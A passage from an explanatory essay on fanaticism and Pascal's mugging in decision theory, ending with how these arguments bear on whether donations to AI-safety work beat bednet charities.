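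He proposes Separability for Independent Options ("option" is his word for a lottery), the principle that adding an unaffected part of the world does not change which of two lotteries is better, as long as the lotteries' results give no information about that part. Events in ancient Egypt usually meet this condition, but the coin example does not, because the same coin decides the prizes in both places.

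The restricted principle turns the Egyptology objection into a direct argument for fanaticism. Stochastic Dominance implies that, with enough uncertainty about the past, a long shot plus the past is better than a safe option plus the past. If the past is independent of both options, the long shot must also be better on its own. The argument does not depend on what you might learn, so Russell's proof about Negative Reflection does not affect it.

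Wilkinson also points out that the two principles together imply almost every verdict of expected value theory, not just fanaticism. For example, a 51 per cent chance of saving two million people would have to be better than saving one million for certain. Many people who accept ordinary risk aversion will see this as a reason to doubt the restricted principle.

### Does the restriction have a reason of its own?

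Russell worries that, in all such repairs, whatever supports the restricted principle seems to support the full one just as well. Wilkinson considers several answers.

His simplest answer is that we should keep as much of Separability as Stochastic Dominance and transitivity allow. This explains why we must give up the full principle, but not why the restriction should depend on whether the lotteries are independent.

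He also considers a defence based on risk. H plus H doubles a bet, while T plus H hedges it, so perhaps the two should not count as equally good. He rejects this defence because the restricted principle rules out nearly all sensitivity to risk.

A stronger version of the Sure Thing Principle, one that covers infinitely many answers, would support the restricted principle but not the full one. But fanatics cannot accept this stronger version. Two separate St. Petersburg lotteries with the same prizes are equally good. Yet the second is better than any amount the first could pay, so the stronger version would imply that the second is better overall.

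Wilkinson's best answer is a narrower principle, the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It covers questions where every answer leaves you with the same pair of lotteries, except that all the values have moved up or down by a fixed amount. If one lottery is at least as good as the other given each answer, it is at least as good before you learn the answer. The principle applies to the Indus Valley case, where learning about the past only adds a constant to both lotteries, but not to the two St. Petersburg lotteries, where each result gives you a different comparison, such as the lottery against 2 lives, 4 lives or 8 lives.

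This gives a reason for the restriction that does not also support full Separability. It is easier to see why you should be able to ignore the answers when they make no relevant difference to the choice than when they make a difference but favour the same side. Wilkinson has in effect repaired the Indology argument with a principle that fanatics can accept. People who discount small probabilities but keep Background Independence and Stochastic Dominance have to reject that principle, which is a real disadvantage of their view.

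Wilkinson's reply has two limits. First, defenders of bounded utility can accept the new principle, because they already deny that a constant shift makes no difference, so against them Wilkinson must again rely on the simpler Egyptology objection. Second, that objection drew its persuasiveness from the intuition that distant events we cannot affect are irrelevant to what we should do. In the coin example you cannot affect the distant galaxy either, yet anyone who counts only lives and accepts Stochastic Dominance must base the choice between H and T on it. Wilkinson can explain why independent events should not matter, but he can no longer say that unaffected events never do.

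### Kowalczyk's rescue argument

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends fanaticism about saving lives without using Separability. A volcano threatens two islands. You can take your boat to the small island, where one person lives, and be certain of arriving, or to the large one, where four live, with a 1 in 3 chance of arriving. You have a list of all five people but do not know who is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 1/5 chance of rescue. Heading for the large one gives each of them a 1/3 × 4/5, or 4/15, chance, which is better for everybody.

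Kowalczyk then argues that it cannot matter who is saved, so the large island is also the better choice when you know who lives where. The same reasoning applies at the mugger's odds. If you have a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of reaching an island of 100 quadrillion people, trying to reach it gives everyone on the list about ten times the chance of survival they would have if you saved one person for certain.

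This is awkward for people who discount small probabilities. Even they would normally want a higher chance of survival for themselves, however slight the increase, and here everyone gets one. They can still discount small probabilities when they judge the overall result, but then they must prefer an option that is worse for each person.

Kowalczyk describes two ways of helping an infinite row of people. Both save the same numbers with the same probabilities, but one gives every person a better chance of being saved. The argument's premises therefore contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist, and Russell's worry about arbitrary restrictions applies again.

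Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single correct meaning in such cases. He compares this to a puzzle of Galileo's. Only some whole numbers are squares, which suggests that there are fewer squares than whole numbers. But the squares can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, which suggests that there are equally many. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and we need not choose one as the true meaning of "fewer" for infinite ones. Likewise, fanaticism could be true on every acceptable meaning of "better", even if those meanings give different answers about the infinite row.

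The comparison weakens Russell's worry, since Galileo's puzzle gives us no reason to doubt how we count finite collections. But opponents of fanaticism already dispute Kowalczyk's principles in finite cases, while no one disputes finite counting.

### Tarsney's middle position

Both sides have mostly asked whether long shots are better than safe options. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, asks what rationality requires and distinguishes three answers. Fanatics think you must prefer a long shot when its prize is large enough. Anti-fanatics think that in some cases you must prefer the safe option, however large the prize. Permissivists deny both requirements.

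Tarsney first argues that anti-fanatics need a broader view than they usually state. Real choices are rarely between certainty and a tiny chance. A voter, for instance, might slightly raise a candidate's 50 per cent chance of winning, or stay home and enjoy an hour of television whoever wins. Anyone who objects to chasing tiny probabilities should also object to chasing tiny changes in larger ones. So a thorough anti-fanatic must always prefer some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, no matter how much better one outcome is than the other.

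This view leads in a circle. To keep the numbers small, suppose that an anti-fanatic always prefers a sure gain of 1 to any shift of one-third of the probability. Here are four lotteries with three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds 1 to every state and then takes 4 from one of them. The anti-fanatic prefers B to A, C to B, and D to C. But D gives 3 for certain and A gives 4 for certain, so she must also prefer A to D. A smaller cut-off only makes the circle longer. With a cut-off of 1 in 10¹⁵, the circle would have at least 10¹⁵ steps, which Tarsney grants would make her difficult to exploit.

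Bounded utility avoids the circle because it is not anti-fanatical in every case. When a very good outcome is already likely, a sure improvement adds almost nothing to expected utility, so a tiny reduction in the probability of a bad outcome can add more.

Tarsney does not take this as a victory for fanaticism, because even a weak form of it follows from the same example only if a rational person can rank every pair of lotteries, which he doubts. He recommends that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive leave some pairs unranked. Such a person could treat each choice as settling a preference. She might trade A for B and B for C, but she would then refuse to trade C for D, because her choices have committed her to ranking C at least as high as A, and A is better than D. On this view, Pascal could rationally either keep his wallet or pay.

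Wilkinson's repaired argument also fails to rule out the middle position. The same-but-shifted principle applies only when one lottery is at least as good as the other, and on the middle position neither is. The full principle of Separability for Independent Options rules the position out, but the narrower principle meant to justify it does not.

An argument that Russell discusses uses a single coin flip to show that the middle position, which leaves some lotteries unranked, also violates Negative Reflection. Suppose that a safe option and a long shot are unranked, and that they stay unranked if a small bonus is added to either. One lottery gives you the safe option on heads and the long shot on tails. Another gives you the long shot on heads and the safe option on tails, plus the bonus either way. The second lottery is better by Stochastic Dominance. But once you see how the coin landed,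 you are again comparing the safe option with the long shot, and they are unranked even with the bonus added to one of them.

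## What the dispute means for spending on AI risk

The choice between a safe option and a long shot matters in practice for arguments about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much would be lost if such a catastrophe kept humanity from settling the stars. Russell reports that Bostrom's most conservative estimate suggests that cutting existential risk by one in a million million million million (10⁻²⁴) would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. This holds only if the future is worth more than 10²⁹ lives, since 10²⁹ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁵. Anyone who chose to cut the risk would let 100,000 people die, and the cut would almost certainly make no difference.

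Russell separates two ideas in this argument. One is that a very large happy population is extremely good, as totalism implies. The other is that an absurdly small chance of something that good can be worth a large cost. You could accept the second idea at Bostrom's odds and still reject fanaticism if you stopped pursuing such chances below some even smaller probability. But hardly anyone who wants a limit would put it below 10⁻²⁴.

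### A mugging without magic

Bostrom's mugger needed magic powers to promise such large rewards. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a present-day pub uses published estimates of the size of humanity's future. He asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, and that the laboratory needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill.

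Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he thinks the pint has a one in a million chance of making the difference, so the overall chance is one in a quadrillion. Since about ten quadrillion people might live on Earth over the next billion years, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway. This cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000. (The dialogue mistakenly gives 200 days.) That is still a lot for £2, and he buys the pint.

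Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would not have protected Pascal at first, because his chance of the payoff was 1 in 1 quadrillion. It would have protected him after his objection, which lowered the chance of securing the full billion years to 1 in 100 quadrillion.

The mugger then warns Pascal that small chances of huge future effects will keep determining his choices for the rest of his life. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he is slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal invents an opposing possibility, that the same shop's calming blue packaging might keep some future leader from a rash decision. But the two possibilities are unlikely to balance exactly, and even the smallest difference can decide the choice for someone who maximises expected value. Wilkinson suspected that he could refuse a moral mugger because a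 mugger acts strategically. That reply doesn't help Pascal here, because nobody is trying to exploit him when he chooses a shop.

### How longtermists use Wilkinson's argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the view that what matters most about our actions now is their effect on the far future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1 per cent this century, and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. On these figures, $1 billion would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, and each $100 would do as much expected good as saving a trillion lives, compared with about 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bednets.

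Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail, but they reply that the drawbacks of avoiding it may be too serious. Their 2021 working paper cites Beckstead and Thomas in support, and Elliott Thornley's summary of it for the Global Priorities Institute also cites Wilkinson. If Wilkinson is right that every alternative to fanaticism is worse, then longtermists can defend relying on tiny probabilities. Russell's proof weakens this reply, since fanatics must also give up attractive principles.

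Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be small enough to be a problem. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets against risks of about one in a million, roughly the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive or a 35-mile bicycle ride. A 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe is ten times higher. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about one-in-a-million risks. But Greaves and MacAskill are less sure that this reply works for individual donors. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 gift cuts it by 1 in 10 billion, and people take few everyday precautions against risks that small.

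### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Critics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging sometimes mean that the catastrophe itself is very unlikely. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a debate speech, compares the fear of AI to Pascal's wager and calls the evidence for it negligible.

Most people who have estimated the risk put it much higher than that. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, reports that people working in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. These answers came from informal conversations and may be skewed upwards, since people who think the danger is high are more likely to work in AI safety. The blogger's own guess is about 1 per cent.

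Broader groups give lower figures. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, cites a 2023 exercise in which specialists on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median specialist said 6 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Both studies are older than today's AI models, and all these numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Still, a critic who treats the risk as negligible has to explain why all these groups are wrong by a factor of thousands or more. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues, in a dispute about insect suffering, that the mugging could at most justify ignoring really low probabilities, not every risk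 below 50 per cent.

Even if an AI catastrophe is likely, spending to prevent it can be a Pascal's mugging if the spending is very unlikely to make the difference. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but you would still be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

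The chance of averting an AI catastrophe depends on who is acting. A government or a whole research field might have a reasonable chance even if a single donor has almost none. So a high estimate of the danger may be a good argument for government action but a poor guide to where one person should send $2,000. The LessWrong post concludes that a typical reader's chance is high enough anyway, because she is only about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since almost everybody is a few acquaintances away from a president and very few people change what a president does.

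### A $2,000 donation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1 billion of work on AI safety cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $2,000 provides one 500,000th of the money. Her chance of being decisive is therefore

0.001 × 2,000/1,000,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or 2 in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, she saves 16 lives in expectation, without counting any future generations. In Dyson's Wager, Wilkinson lets the same $2,000 save one life for certain through bednets, and at Greaves and MacAskill's rate it would save half a life on average.

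On these figures, a donor can prefer AI safety without accepting either fanaticism or longtermism, as long as she gives full weight to a chance of 2 in a billion. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, which is a hundred times lower, her gift saves only 0.16 of a life among people now alive, less than the half a life it would save through bednets. To match bednets, $1 billion has to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. If it cuts the risk by less than that, the case for AI work depends on counting future generations.

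The donation might also do harm, for instance by funding research that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. So the 0.1 percentage points must be what remains after subtracting the chance of causing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also expect early money to do more good than later money, in which case a small gift should achieve at least its proportional share.

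### One gift or all gifts together

The $2,000 gift's chance of 2 in a billion is 4 million times Monton's threshold, so he would count it in full. The much stricter eighteenth-century thresholds, Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768, rule out the gift but not the whole $1 billion programme, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

Suppose 500,000 people are each considering a $2,000 gift, and each applies Condorcet's threshold to her own gift. None of them gives, although together they could have bought a reduction in risk that they all think is worth the price. A commenter on the LessWrong post uses a similar case to argue that the worry about Pascal's mugging fails whenever many small actions add up to a large change. A billionaire who applied the threshold to each dollar separately would also give nothing, which can't be right.

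If the threshold applies to all gifts together, someone has to decide which gifts to group. If the group included everyone who ever meets a mugger, the threshold would exclude almost nothing, because with enough muggers, each with an independent chance of being honest, some would probably keep their promises. It makes more sense to group contributions to the same project. At least on the assumptions above, more money for AI safety can raise the chance of success to a level that nobody would ignore. This is not true of Dyson's research, because all the gifts fail if the universe has the wrong structure.

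Grouping does not completely solve the problem for an individual donor. Her choice does not affect whether the other donors give, and she controls only her own 2 in a billion. If she cares about the difference she makes herself, as Monton's argument about living only once suggests, she may still apply the threshold to that figure.

### Why people who reject fanaticism might still donate

Tarsney gives another reason to fund work on AI risk, one that does not depend on fanaticism. He applies the reasoning of the Egyptology objection to real donations. That reasoning needs only Stochastic Dominance and enough uncertainty about the rest of the world. His rough rule is that a long shot with an enormous prize dominates a safe option if the long shot's chance of success is greater than s/R, where s is the value of the safe option and R is the width of the middle half of the probability distribution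 for the value of everything we cannot affect.

He argues that R is at least in the billions of human lives, because we know so little about how many people and animals have lived and how well their lives went. If R is one billion lives and s is one life, the long shot needs a chance of more than about 1 in a billion. The $2,000 gift just meets that threshold, but Balfour's pint does not. At $2,000 a life, £2 could save about a thousandth of a life, so the pint would need a chance of about 1 in a trillion, a thousand times higher than Pascal's.

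This result fits common sense quite well, since it supports ordinary philanthropy aimed at reducing large risks and still lets Pascal refuse to buy the drink. Tarsney adds that it does not require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day in case you are carrying a germ that could end humanity. But the rule assumes that value adds up across lives and that the uncertainty has fat tails, so a donor who doubts either assumption can still choose bednets.

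### Russell's plan for the next mugging

All these calculations assume that the donor's probabilities are accurate. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a draft sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that he may misjudge probabilities. A gang of muggers is preying on people who maximise expected utility, and Arnauld wants Pascal to decide now how to respond to the next mugger.

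They start with a simple model. Half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a prize that looks like a 50 per cent profit on a wallet worth 1 util:

- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. The offer is really worth about 0.75 utils, so he should plan to refuse.
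- If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ happy days. The offer is really worth about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to accept.

Pascal finds it bizarre that he should pay only the mugger who seems less trustworthy.

Arnauld then considers estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given number of orders of magnitude. These errors inflate expected value, because overestimating by some factor adds far more than underestimating by the same factor removes. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

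In Russell's main model, Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates are off by about three orders of magnitude. If he estimates 10⁻¹², Russell says he should divide that by 225. He should then refuse an offer that seems to return a hundred times the value of his wallet, but accept one that seems to return a thousand times.

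The number 225 does not follow from the model as Russell describes it. Combining Pascal's prior view with an estimate of 10⁻¹² gives a distribution centred near 10^−14.8, but its upper tail raises the average to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². That is above the estimate, so Pascal should not lower it. He should lower an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of about nine. Even with this correction, Pascal should generally still lower surprisingly high estimates and raise surprisingly low ones, and for any estimate some large enough offer is worth taking.

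Arnauld suggests that the same errors could mislead well-meaning people in the twenty-first century choosing between nets that ward off deadly fevers and an attempt to build "magical machines". Nobody is trying to rob them, but their estimates may still be too high. Allowing for error can undo the modest case for AI safety, which counts only people alive today, but it has little effect on the astronomical case. If the donor in the $2,000 example had to divide her estimate by 225, her 16 expected lives would shrink to 0.07, and bednets would be the better choice. The same cut would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's trillion lives per $100 to about 4 billion, which would not change their conclusion.
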